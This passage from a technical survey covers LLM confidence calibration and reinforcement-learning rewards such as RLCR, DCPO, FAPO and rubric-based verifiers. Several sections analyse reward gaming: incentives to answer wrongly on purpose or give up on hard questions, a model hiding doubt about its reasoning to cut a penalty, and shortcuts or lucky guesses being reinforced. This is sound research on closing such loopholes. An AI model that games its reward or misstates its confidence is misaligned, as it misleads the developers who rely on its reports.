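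In the sixth area, models chose before answering whether to answer directly for full credit, take a hint for half credit, or decline for quarter credit. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 answered directly 98.6% of the time. Cacioli interprets this as monitoring without acting on it, but answering directly may have been the best policy. Because a hint can earn at most half credit, a model should answer directly whenever its chance of being right is above one half. Sonnet scored 0.91 out of 1 on this task.

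All of these results concern right and wrong answers, so they correspond to the test that model A passes.

### Self-assessment or familiar topics

When training improves a model's confidence estimates, the model may have learned to assess its own state, or only that it tends to do badly on certain kinds of question. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, tried to separate these possibilities. They fine-tuned ten small open models, each with a probe, to predict before answering a multiple-choice question how much probability they would give to the correct option. The models' stated confidence before training was almost uncorrelated with this probability (r = 0.04), while the trained probes' predictions reached a correlation of 0.73. Part of that gain may come from using a probe instead of asking the model to state its confidence.

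The key comparison is with output consistency, which measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are on one option:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

where H is the entropy of the probabilities (a measure of how spread out they are) and M is the number of options. If a model gives 97% to one wrong option out of four and 1% to each of the others, its accuracy is 0.01 but its consistency is 0.88. Such questions show which of the two quantities the trained confidence follows.

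On held-out medical topics, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (r = 0.94) than with accuracy (r = 0.81). It was often far too high on questions where the model reliably picked the same wrong option. On arithmetic, where the test questions were much more like the training questions, confidence correlated almost perfectly with accuracy (r = 0.99) and less strongly with consistency (r = 0.84).

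Yax and colleagues then tested whether similarity to the training questions explained the difference. After models were trained on arithmetic, their confidence tracked accuracy on other arithmetic questions but tracked consistency on science and medicine questions. Across 38,581 test questions, the further a question's meaning was from the training data, the more confidence tracked consistency rather than accuracy. Moving the probe to the middle of the network preserved confidence's link with consistency but largely removed its link with accuracy.

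Self-assessment therefore seems to be more accurate but less genuine near the training data, where it reflects the model's record on familiar topics, which an outside observer could also learn. Elsewhere, it reflects how strongly the model favours one answer, which is a real property of the model's own state but doesn't reveal confident mistakes. Neither signal is likely to identify a lucky success that comes from memory, because a model can strongly favour a recalled answer even when the derivation it gives is bad. The study could not test this directly because its models answered without a chain of thought.

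Reasoning can make a model's consistency a less reliable sign that its answer is correct. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. The models made fewer mistakes with reasoning on, but their wrong answers matched more often in all ten comparisons. For the 32-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the rate of matching rose from 0.30 to 0.49.

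*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that models have some access to their internal states. The researchers gave models questions with a competing false answer, such as the claim that the capital of France is New York. They measured how strongly each answer was present in the activations, showed the model examples labeled with those strengths, and had it predict the strength in new cases. Models often did this well above chance. When the researchers amplified one answer inside the network, the predictions shifted, which the wording of the question can't easily explain. But the strength of a belief is, again, separate from the quality of the reasoning behind it.

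### How often leading models guess

For the strongest models, the testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often they answer when they should admit ignorance. Its test has 3,000 open-answer factual questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The definition of the "hallucination rate" is in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*:

rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

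If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 24 wrong and declines 16, its rate is 24/40, or 60%.

*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis gives the lowest rate on the test, 4%, for both Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. Claude Fable 5.2 is the most accurate model on the test and gets 79% of the questions right. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, is 67, so it gets about 12% of the questions wrong, which is more than half of the 21% it doesn't get right.

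These rates can change quickly. GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51% in September, compared with 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that this improvement did not reduce accuracy. The later 59% may not mean that OpenAI's models got worse again, because Artificial Analysis removed easy questions from the test in October.

More reasoning can make overconfidence worse. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that o3-mini's calibration error rose by 7 percentage points from its low to its high reasoning setting, though a Claude model's rose by only 2.

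A low rate does not prove good monitoring. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates, at 8%, and a model that declined every question would score 0%. The rate also leaves out right answers, so it doesn't distinguish lucky guesses from knowledge.

### How a good score can mislead

A mixture of easy and hard questions can inflate AUROC. Suppose a model gets 95% of the easy half right and 30% of the hard half. A judge that gives every easy question a 95% chance of being answered correctly and every hard question a 30% chance has an AUROC of 0.85 and perfect calibration without looking at any attempts. Comparing good and bad attempts at the same question avoids this problem. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) did this with probes on models that pass text through the same layers repeatedly. Early in the reasoning, activations added little to a prediction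 based on difficulty and other simple features, but they could separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

Another model may predict the first model's errors just as well, so testers should give a second model the same questions and attempts and compare the two AUROCs. If the scores match, the first model has shown no special access to its own thinking, though its judgements may still be useful for training. Testers should also try a simple rule, such as one based only on output length. Althoubi found that length alone reached an AUROC of 0.965 on one benchmark. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), one probe trained to locate failures scored 0.43, while a rule based on length scored 0.45.

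The confidence scale also matters. Models asked for a number from 0 to 100 tend to choose round ones, which creates many ties. Cacioli cites work by Dai (2026) in which switching to a 0–20 scale substantially changed the measured discrimination. Turning reasoning on can also reverse what a signal predicts. In Althoubi's tests of an 8-billion-parameter model, a high probability for the answer's tokens predicted a right answer when reasoning was off and a wrong one when it was on.

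Finally, a good AUROC may make little difference to decisions. Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting votes among a model's answers by confidence, in 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark, and none reliably beat a simple majority vote. In training, developers decide which successes to reinforce. If they kept only model A's high-confidence right answers, they would have 30 sound ones and 15 lucky ones, so a third would still be lucky.

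## Rewarding a model for accurate confidence

Under plain RLVR, a correct answer earns 1, while a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance both earn 0. A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore earns 0.05 on average, which is more than the model gets for admitting ignorance. Mehul Damani, a doctoral student at MIT, says in MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"* that "the model naturally learns to guess when it is unsure."

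Outcome reward can also make a model more confident. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on mathematics with GRPO. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 also rose, but it still got more than half of the problems wrong. Ma and colleagues attribute the increase in confidence to the objective, because a model that puts all its probability on one right solution gets the highest possible reward. However, a model that spreads its probability over many right solutions gets the same reward, so the objective doesn't require this certainty.

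### The RLCR reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and earns

R = z − (q − z)²

where z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared gap is the Brier score, which dates from a 1950 article on weather forecasting. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right:

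| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −0.40 |

If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states confidence q, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². This is highest when q equals p, where it is p². Statisticians call a score a proper scoring rule if its average is highest when the stated confidence is honest.

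Under RLCR, a model does best by giving the answer it thinks most likely and stating its true confidence. Adding a calibration term could create a perverse incentive, because a model can be perfectly calibrated by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. But RLCR rewards this with exactly 0, while an honest attempt earns p² on average, where p is the chance of being right, so the reward grows as the answer becomes more likely to be correct.

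This works because the Brier penalty never exceeds 1, the reward for a right answer. The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, has no such limit. It adds ln q to the reward for a right answer and ln(1 − q) to the reward for a wrong one. With honest confidence, the answer with a 30% chance would earn 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.7 ln 0.7 ≈ −0.31 on average. The model would earn more, about 0, by giving a deliberately wrong answer with confidence near zero.

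### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage. They removed some of the necessary passages, so the model often had to answer with incomplete information. After plain RLVR, the model was right 63.0% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, the same error it would get by claiming certainty about every answer. With RLCR, the error fell to 0.03 and accuracy was 62.1%. RLCR also improved discrimination, raising AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69. On mathematics, RLCR reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, and accuracy was almost the same (72.7% against 72.9%).

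The reward contributed more than the written reflection. Prompting the plain RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence reduced its error on HotpotQA only to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even when told to skip the analysis. A separate classifier, trained to predict whether the RLVR model's answers were right, matched RLCR on mathematical calibration and did better on discrimination (0.78 against 0.67). However, it required running a second large model.

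Calibration was worse on unfamiliar tasks. Across six other benchmarks, the HotpotQA-trained RLCR model had an average calibration error of 0.21, compared with 0.46 after plain RLVR and 0.40 before any training. When asked the same question repeatedly, it also sometimes gave contradictory answers high confidences that added up to more than 1.

In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) extended the reward to responses that list several candidate answers, each with its own confidence. Where only one answer can be right, their format reward requires the confidences to add up to at most 100%. In one medical example, the model gives tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%. Even if tuberculosis is correct, the response shows that choosing it was partly a guess. The drawback was that the first answer became less accurate. On a set of diagnosis tasks, it was right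 43% of the time, compared with 55% for a model trained with RLCR to give a single answer.

### When calibration costs accuracy

Later work found that RLCR could reduce accuracy more than Damani and colleagues had reported. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) compared it with plain RLVR on mathematics and measured losses from less than 1 percentage point to 7 points across three models. In Ma and colleagues' tests on AIME 2024, RLCR scored 32.8% and GRPO 40.0%, a gap of about two problems in a competition with only 30. Across five mathematics benchmarks, RLCR averaged 56.5%, while GRPO averaged 57.4% or 60.4%, depending on how Ma and colleagues measured confidence.

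Ma and colleagues attribute the loss to a conflict between the updates for accuracy and calibration. If a model is overconfident on average but still more confident when right than when wrong, making its right attempts more likely also makes its high-confidence attempts more likely. Its average confidence then rises when calibration requires it to fall. They proved that in this case the two updates point in partly opposite directions. The proof treats the model's accuracy as a fixed target for confidence, although an increase in accuracy would itself close part of the gap between them. The result is compatible with the guarantee for RLCR, which concerns the best possible policy and not the steps training takes toward it.

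Their remedy, decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), computes two advantages for each rollout. The reward for a right answer affects only the tokens of the reasoning and answer, and a separate reward affects only the tokens that state the confidence:

target = λ · (share of the group that is right) + (1 − λ) · z

confidence reward = −|q − target|

The group's success rate makes the target less noisy, while z lets the target differ between right and wrong attempts at the same problem. The confidence reward is never applied directly to the answer tokens, so it does not encourage the model to answer wrongly on purpose. Over the five benchmarks, DCPO reached an accuracy of 60.8% and a calibration error of 0.128. RLCR's calibration error was similar, at 0.139, so DCPO's main benefit over RLCR was accuracy. When Ma and colleagues removed only the separation, accuracy fell to 57.3% and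 calibration error doubled to 0.258. *UCPO* (2026) also uses separation, but between rollouts, normalising the rewards of certain and uncertain rollouts independently.

The absolute gap that DCPO uses isn't a proper scoring rule, so it can favor a model that misstates its confidence. Suppose a quarter of the attempts in a group are right, λ is 0.5, and the model can't tell which attempts those are. The target is 0.625 for right attempts and 0.125 for wrong ones. Since most attempts are wrong, the average gap is smallest when the model always states 0.125, which is half the honest figure of 0.25.

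### Conditions for a reward that can't be gamed

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which confidence rewards give a model no reason to answer wrongly on purpose. Let f(q) be the reward for a right answer with confidence q and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. For smooth rewards, the conditions are

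f′(q)/(q − 1) = g′(q)/q ≤ 0 for every q between 0 and 1

f(0) ≥ g(0)

where f′ and g′ are the rates at which the rewards change with q, and the values at 0 are limits as q approaches 0. The equality makes honest confidence the best choice. The inequality after it ensures that higher confidence never lowers the reward for a right answer or raises the reward for a wrong one. The last condition means that, at the lowest confidence, being right must pay at least as much as being wrong.

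For RLCR with a weight k on the Brier score, f(q) = 1 − k(1 − q)² and g(q) = −kq². Both ratios equal −2k, so honesty is always best. But f(0) = 1 − k and g(0) = 0, so the last condition requires k to be at most 1. The original RLCR reward uses k = 1, the largest safe weight. With k = 2, an honest attempt with probability p of being right earns 2p² − p on average, which is negative when p is below one half. A developer who doubled the calibration term to get better confidence would therefore reward the model for giving up on hard questions.

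Tan and colleagues observed this in training. They used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and a version of HotpotQA with missing passages, divided by difficulty:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Correctness minus Brier score (k = 1) | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score (k = 2) | 53% | 23% | 10% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20% | 6% | 2% |

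With the unsafe rewards, the model lost the largest share of its accuracy on hard questions, and it sometimes answered "Unknown" with confidence 0. That answer is honest, but a model that stops attempting hard questions can't learn to solve them. When the reward was only the Brier or logarithmic score, accuracy was close to zero on every dataset.

The conditions describe incentives, and training didn't always follow them. Doubling the Brier score did almost no damage on Big-Math, but it reduced accuracy to nearly zero on another mathematics set, DeepMath-103K. One reward, which penalises overconfidence especially heavily, satisfied all the conditions but still lowered accuracy on the easy part of DeepMath-103K from 53% to 33%. Developers should therefore track accuracy by difficulty during training, even when a reward is safe in theory.

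### Feeding self-judgement back into learning

RLCR rewards the confidence a model states. In two methods from 2026, the model's judgement of an attempt instead determines how strongly it learns from that attempt.

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, wanted a model's stated confidence in each sentence to match how consistently it would give the same content in repeated responses. For each rollout, they measured F, the share of sentences whose stated confidence came close enough to that consistency. They also asked the model to predict this share and scored the prediction P by

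Z = 1 − (P − F)²

Their method, RLMF, divides each rollout's advantage into a part for faithful confidence and a part for everything else, including right answers and format. The method multiplies the faithfulness part by 1 + Z if that part is above the group's average, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Suppose 80% of the sentences in a strong rollout have faithful confidence. If the model predicted that share to be 70%, the multiplier is 1.99. If it predicted 10%, the multiplier is 1.51.

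Liu and colleagues trained models on 2,000 factual questions and tested them on ten benchmarks, scoring faithfulness from 0 to 1. Qwen3-8B scored 0.54 before training, 0.51 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.83 after RLMF. Its accuracy was 57% with RLMF and 59% without. RLMF raised the faithfulness of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model only from 0.77 to 0.84, with accuracy about the same.

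The ordinary reinforcement learning baseline has no multiplier. Since the multiplier is never below 1, some of the gain could come from giving more weight to all strong rollouts, whether or not the model judged them well. Comparing against a constant multiplier of about the same average size would separate the two effects. The target also has little to do with soundness, because a model that always makes the same mistake can faithfully state 100% confidence in it.

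Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Hindsight*, have the model make an attempt and then, before the checker scores it, answer a separate prompt asking whether the attempt will succeed. Combining the prediction with the outcome gives four cells:

| | Attempt succeeds | Attempt fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Model predicts success** | Confident success | Overconfident failure |
| **Model predicts failure** | Underconfident success | Aware failure |

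The method multiplies the update by 1 + α · s, where s is 1 if the prediction was wrong and 0 if it was right. With the default α of 1, an unexpected success therefore counts twice as much as an expected one. Zhang and colleagues interpret an unexpected success as a sign of an ability that the model's predictions don't yet reflect. But if the model predicted failure because it was guessing, the method doubles the reinforcement of a lucky guess. RLCR does the opposite, giving a right answer a reward of 0.99 at 90% confidence and 0.19 at 10%.

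Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model answering science questions. Late in training, the baseline model failed on 34.2% of the attempts it expected to succeed. With α = 0.5, this rate fell to 20.9%, and average accuracy rose from 63.0% to 65.7%. Doubling the weight of randomly chosen attempts gave nearly the same accuracy, 65.4%, but left the rate of overconfident failure at 33.3%. Doubling the weight of all failures reduced that rate to 25.0%. Most of the improvement in calibration seems to come from learning more from failures, and little of the gain in accuracy seems to come from choosing surprising attempts.

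Unexpected successes made up only 2.7% of attempts in the single-step tasks, so these results provide little evidence about whether to reinforce them. They made up 14% to 35% of attempts when the model acted as a personal assistant over several turns. In that setting, the method raised average scores by 4 to 15 points with all three base training methods. With α = 2 and GRPO, the model began to predict failure almost every time. This made overconfident failures rare, but its predictions were less accurate than with α = 1. None of these figures measures how many unexpected successes came from sound reasoning. Grading the reasoning in a sample of them would show whether to give them more weight or less.

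### Why calibration does not establish soundness

Low confidence in a right answer is a useful sign of luck if the model was unsure because it was guessing. It doesn't help detect an invalid shortcut that works reliably. If a model has learned that such a shortcut succeeds on 95% of its training tasks, an accurate confidence in its answer is 95%. RLCR then gives the shortcut an average reward of 0.90 (0.95²), compared with 0.81 for sound reasoning that succeeds 90% of the time. The shortcut's advantage is 0.09 under RLCR, up from 0.05 under plain outcome reward.

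The two invented models that judged the same 100 attempts show the problem in numbers. Model A can't distinguish sound successes from lucky ones, while model B does so perfectly. Suppose that both are perfectly calibrated. Model A states 90% or 18%, and model B states 90% or 30%. If the 100 attempts form one group, the average advantages are:

| Training method | Sound successes | Lucky successes |
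|---|---|---|
| GRPO, either model | +0.92 | +0.92 |
| RLCR, model A | +0.83 | +0.83 |
| RLCR, model B | +1.14 | +0.25 |
| Prospective Hindsight with GRPO, model A | +1.08 | +1.08 |
| Prospective Hindsight with GRPO, model B | +0.92 | +1.85 |

RLCR reinforces lucky successes much less if the model's confidence reflects soundness, as model B's does. But the reward doesn't encourage that kind of confidence. Model A receives an average reward of 0.42 per attempt and model B receives 0.38, because model A better predicts which answers will be right. Training on this reward would therefore teach model B to raise its confidence in lucky successes when it could tell that the answer was likely to be right, even if it had identified the reasoning as bad.

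RLCR's smaller reward for correct answers given with low confidence can also lose its effect on hard tasks. If all 16 rollouts in a group state 10% confidence, the right ones earn 0.19 and the wrong ones −0.01. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which magnifies this small difference and gives each rollout the same advantage it would get under plain outcome reward. The smaller reward has an effect only when stated confidence varies within the group.

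Lee and Lee tried to address the gap between answers and reasoning by having the model state two confidences, one in its answer (a) and one in its reasoning (r). Their method, RL-ARC, subtracts an extra penalty from the RLCR reward:

0.4 · (a − r)² if the answer is right

0.15 · r² if the answer is wrong

The penalty discourages a model from being confident in a right answer while doubting the reasoning behind it. But the penalty depends only on the two stated confidences and whether the answer was right, so the confidence in reasoning that maximizes expected reward depends only on the chance of a right answer. If that chance is 70%, the model maximizes expected reward by stating a confidence of about 0.67 in the answer and 0.58 in the reasoning, whether or not the reasoning is valid. A model that doubts its reasoning but expects to be right can reduce the penalty by hiding the doubt.

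On unfamiliar tasks, Qwen2.5-7B trained with RL-ARC had a calibration error of 0.16, compared with 0.20 for RLCR and 0.50 for plain RLVR. Its accuracy was close to RLVR's. Much of the improvement in calibration came from lower confidence overall. When Lee and Lee shuffled the stated confidences among the answers, the error rose only to 0.19. The model's AUROC on these tasks was 0.54, barely above chance.

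Lee and Lee also measured what they call shallow reasoning, the share of attempts that had a right answer but incorrect or irrelevant reasoning. RL-ARC reduced it more than RLVR or RLCR did. This suggests that asking a model about its reasoning may help even without a reward for judging it correctly, but the measurement relied on a language model judge, which Lee and Lee acknowledge can make mistakes. Rewarding accurate confidence in the reasoning itself would require labels for whether the reasoning was valid, which an answer key doesn't provide.

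## Using a separate verifier to reward sound steps

A verifier checks whether the reasoning behind a right answer was valid. It is usually a second language model, but sometimes a program that checks formal proofs.

Every verifier takes the problem and the attempt as input. Some also receive the correct answer, a marking scheme for that problem, or a formal statement of the problem. The output may be a score for each step, the position of the first error, one mark for the whole attempt, or a pass or fail. The developer can use this output to replace the final-answer check, to reduce the reward for a correct answer, or to set the reward only when the answer check gives no signal. This choice has a large effect on safety because a verifier that can only reduce the reward is much harder to exploit than one that can grant it alone.

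### Where step judges get their labels

Uesato et al. (2022) and Lightman et al. (2023) had people label individual steps of mathematical solutions. A model trained on such labels to score new steps is called a process reward model. Lightman's team released its labels as PRM800K, which researchers still use widely, although *Checking the Checkers* cites an estimate that about 20% of them are wrong. Human labels are expensive, so a later method, Math-Shepherd, scored each step by sampling completions from it. This is the approach that would reward the pupil's second sign error most.

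Two methods from 2026 need few step labels or none. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* trains a step judge only on whether each solution's final answer was right. It assumes that a chain of reasoning is wrong if any step is wrong and right otherwise. After each step t, the judge estimates the probability p_t that the solution so far contains an error. Training then compares the true result with a weighted average of these estimates, where the weights are

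w_t = exp(p_t/T) / Σ exp(p_j/T)

and T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose the estimates after three steps are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. With T = 0.2, the last estimate gets 96% of the weight and the average is 0.87. With T = 1, it gets 53% and the average is 0.52. Simply taking the highest estimate failed, because the judge learned to give meaningful estimates only at the end of the solution.

On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error in a solution, a 7-billion-parameter judge trained this way scored 40.2, compared with 38.1 for the best rival method in the same experiment. The paper acknowledges that the method still trails judges trained on human step labels, and that lucky successes break its assumption. The second problem is a serious weakness for detecting luck, because the method labels every step leading to a right answer as valid, including the pupil's two sign errors.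 The judge may still learn to reject sign errors, since most solutions containing one end in a wrong answer. But a shortcut that usually works appears mostly in solutions labelled correct, so the judge would learn to accept it.

Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, combined a small number of human step labels with many answer labels. Their judge estimates two probabilities for each step: b, that the step breaks reasoning that was valid until then, and r, that it repairs reasoning that contained an error. The probability v that the reasoning is currently valid starts at 1 and changes by

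v_t = v_{t−1}(1 − b_t) + (1 − v_{t−1}) r_t

If a step probably contains a mistake (b = 0.8), v falls to 0.2. If the next step corrects the mistake (r = 0.9, b = 0.05), v rises to 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.91. This kind of judge can therefore approve a solution with a corrected mistake, which many step judges wrongly reject.

Gan and colleagues trained their verifier on a fifth of PRM800K, with three answer-labelled solutions for every step-labelled one. An answer label applies only to the final value of v, and training passes the prediction error back through the chain of updates to earlier steps. A lucky success would therefore teach the verifier that some step had repaired the reasoning when none had. To reduce this problem, they took their answer labels from a collection that another language model had already filtered.

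Gan and colleagues then used their judge in reinforcement learning. Across six mathematics benchmarks, average accuracy was 59.2% before training, 63.0% after plain GRPO and 65.4% with their judge. The best of the other step judges reached 63.3%, while an ordinary step classifier trained on the human labels reached 59.0%, slightly below the accuracy before training. Removing the possibility of repair from their judge lowered accuracy to 63.2%.

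However, the judge's scores counted only when every rollout in a group had failed, which is when plain GRPO learns nothing. This lets the model learn from a good start to a hard problem, but lucky successes are still rewarded, because once any rollout reaches the right answer, the answer check alone determines the rewards.

### Reducing the reward for flawed successes

Ding and colleagues directly targeted lucky successes. Their method, flawed-aware policy optimization (FAPO), uses a small judge to find right answers with invalid steps and rewards them less than right answers with sound reasoning.

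To make training data for the judge, the researchers had models with 7 to 70 billion parameters answer mathematics questions, and kept the solutions with right answers. Qwen3-32B then checked each solution three times for its first error. The researchers kept a solution only if all three checks found the first error in the same place, or all three found no error.

The judge itself started as Qwen3-4B-Instruct and learned by reinforcement learning. It earned 1 for correctly deciding whether a solution was flawed and −1 for a wrong decision. When it correctly called a solution flawed, it also lost

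|predicted position of the error − true position| / number of steps

If the first error in a ten-step solution is at step 4 and the judge names step 7, it loses 0.3 for being three steps off and earns 0.7. Without this deduction, a judge could earn full reward through a lucky success of its own, by guessing that the solution is flawed for a bad reason.

Before training, the small model caught 97.9% of flawed solutions, but about three in ten of its objections were unfounded. Training reduced the unfounded share to one in eight, and the model still caught 91.4% of flawed solutions. Its F1 score on this test was then 89.4, slightly above the 87.8 of the larger model that had labelled its training data.

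In the main training run, a sound success earns 1, a flawed success 0 and a wrong answer −1. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages as usual. The table gives the results for two groups of eight rollouts.

| Group | Reward | Sound | Flawed | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 sound, 2 flawed, 4 wrong | Outcome only | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 2 sound, 2 flawed, 4 wrong | FAPO | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
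| 5 sound, 2 flawed, 1 wrong | Outcome only | +0.38 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 5 sound, 2 flawed, 1 wrong | FAPO | +0.71 | −0.71 | −2.12 |

In the group with four wrong answers, the mean reward is −0.25, so a flawed success, with a reward of 0, is above average and becomes more likely. In the group with one wrong answer, the mean is 0.5, so a flawed success is below average and becomes less likely. The mean is positive, and flawed successes become less likely, exactly when sound rollouts outnumber wrong ones, regardless of how many rollouts are flawed.

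Ding and colleagues intended this change of direction. They think flawed successes help a weak model reach right answers at all, but become harmful once it can produce sound solutions. In an early trial, they gave flawed successes the same reward of −1 as wrong answers from the start. The model improved more slowly at first but ended ahead of one trained with plain outcome reward.

The size of the penalty, λ, determines when training starts to discourage flawed successes. If a flawed success earns 1 − λ, it becomes less likely once the ratio of sound to wrong rollouts exceeds 2/λ − 1. Ding and colleagues tested three penalties on a 7-billion-parameter model, chosen to set this threshold at 2, 1 and 1/2. By their formula, a flawed success would earn 1/3, 0 and −1/3 respectively. The model scored 34.6, 36.8 and 39.6, compared with 32.1 for plain outcome reward. The harshest penalty worked best,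 so the default may reinforce flawed successes for longer than is useful.

The method also protects least against rewarding flawed reasoning on hard problems, where lucky successes are most common. If a group contains two flawed successes, six wrong answers and no sound rollouts, the flawed ones get +1.73, exactly as under plain outcome reward, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the penalty. On easy problems, the method adds information. Eight right answers would normally produce no update, but if two of them are flawed, those two get −1.73 and the six sound ones get +0.58.

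With a 32-billion-parameter model, FAPO raised average accuracy over six benchmarks from 51.0% to 54.8%. The gains included 3.5 points on AIME 2024 and 5 points on a programming benchmark, although the training used only mathematics. Running the judge added less than 20% to training time.

| Flawed share of right answers | Outcome reward | FAPO |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.5% | 7.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 10.9% | 1.7% |
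| GPQA-Diamond (multiple-choice science) | 45.7% | 42.0% |

Qwen3-32B made these measurements and had also labelled the judge's training data, so a flaw it tends to miss would be neither penalised nor counted. Ding and colleagues hand-checked 20 right answers from each model on each benchmark and found the same pattern, with flawed solutions falling from 4 to 2, from 1 to 0 and from 10 to 7. These samples are too small to confirm the size of the effect. The share of flawed solutions on GPQA-Diamond remained high, as expected when a model can often guess among a few options.

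Solutions also became shorter during FAPO training. Ding and colleagues interpret this as a shift from correcting mistakes to solving problems directly, and they count heavy reliance on self-correction as a flaw. Their judge looks for the earliest error, so it may also be penalising solutions that recover properly. A judge with a repair probability, like that of Gan and colleagues, would be a natural alternative.

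### Marking against a rubric

Mang and colleagues gave their judge a rubric for each training problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics, which list criteria for a good solution. The criteria target the flaws found in the earlier study of miracle steps. One might require a solution to check that a divisor isn't zero, or to derive a general rule instead of testing a few cases. Each rubric has to accept any valid method. The researchers dropped problems on which Gemini's answer disagreed with the answer key.

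A 4-billion-parameter judge then reads the problem, the rubric and an attempt, writes an analysis and gives a mark from 0 to 10. It learned by predicting marks that Gemini had given. Gemini writes only one rubric per problem. Mang and colleagues estimate that having it score every step of about ten solutions instead would take some 200 calls.

The rubric mark replaced the outcome reward entirely. The model trained this way produced 50 miracle steps, 71% fewer than the 175 from a model trained on outcomes. Neglected preconditions fell from 232 to 113, and unverified assumptions fell from 213 to 167. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer derivations with more places for small slips. This is a good tradeoff if the aim is to remove luck, since these errors don't produce the right answer.

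On AIME 2024, the chance of at least one correct and soundly reasoned solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Gemini classified which solutions were sound, and it had also generated the rubrics and the scores used to train the judge. Human checks found its verdicts fairly accurate, with an F1 score of 0.90, and not biased towards the rubric-trained model. Even so, a problem counts as solved if Gemini mistakenly accepts just one of the 1,024 attempts.

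The small judge was less reliable. Its F1 score for detecting flawed successes was 0.693, compared with 0.549 for a similar model given a list of common flaws but no rubric, and 0.381 for an existing process reward model. Among solutions with right answers that the small judge marked 10 out of 10, 17.6% were flawed. Mang and colleagues could not separate the benefit of rubrics from that of learning from Gemini, because they had no version in which Gemini marked solutions without a rubric.

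A strong teacher may not be available for problems at the limit of what models can do. In *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics*, Sheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) have the model in training write its own criteria, and a separate fixed model decides which attempts meet them. A criterion counts only if, across several attempts at the same problem, meeting it correlates above 0.2 with getting the right answer. The model also earns reward for the share of its criteria that pass this test, which pushes it to replace criteria that every attempt already meets.

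Sheng and colleagues add the rubric score, which lies between 0 and 1, to an answer reward of 1 or −1. A right answer therefore gets at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0, so good marks for reasoning can't outweigh a wrong answer. The weakness is that criteria are tested by how well they correlate with right answers. Suppose 20 of 100 attempts use a shortcut and 18 of them succeed, while 36 of the other 80 succeed. A criterion that describes the shortcut has a correlation of 0.36 with right answers, so it passes the test and the shortcut gets extra reward. Self-written criteria can reward useful habits, but they can't correct outcome reward when it reinforces the wrong behavior.

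### What a judge's mistakes cost

Of the 54 successes in the invented table of 100 attempts, 36 are sound and 18 are lucky. The table below assumes FAPO's rewards and treats all 100 attempts as one group.

| Judge | Sound passed | Lucky passed | Lucky share of those passed | Average advantage, sound successes | Average advantage, lucky successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 18 | 33% | +0.92 | +0.92 |
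| Perfect | 36 | 0 | 0% | +1.22 | +0.11 |
| Catches 80% of lucky, rejects 10% of sound | 32.4 | 3.6 | 10% | +1.11 | +0.33 |
| Catches 95% of lucky, rejects 50% of sound | 18 | 0.9 | 5% | +1.02 | +0.42 |

An imperfect judge is still useful. If it catches 80% of the lucky successes and wrongly rejects 10% of the sound ones, the lucky share of fully rewarded answers falls from 33% to 10%.

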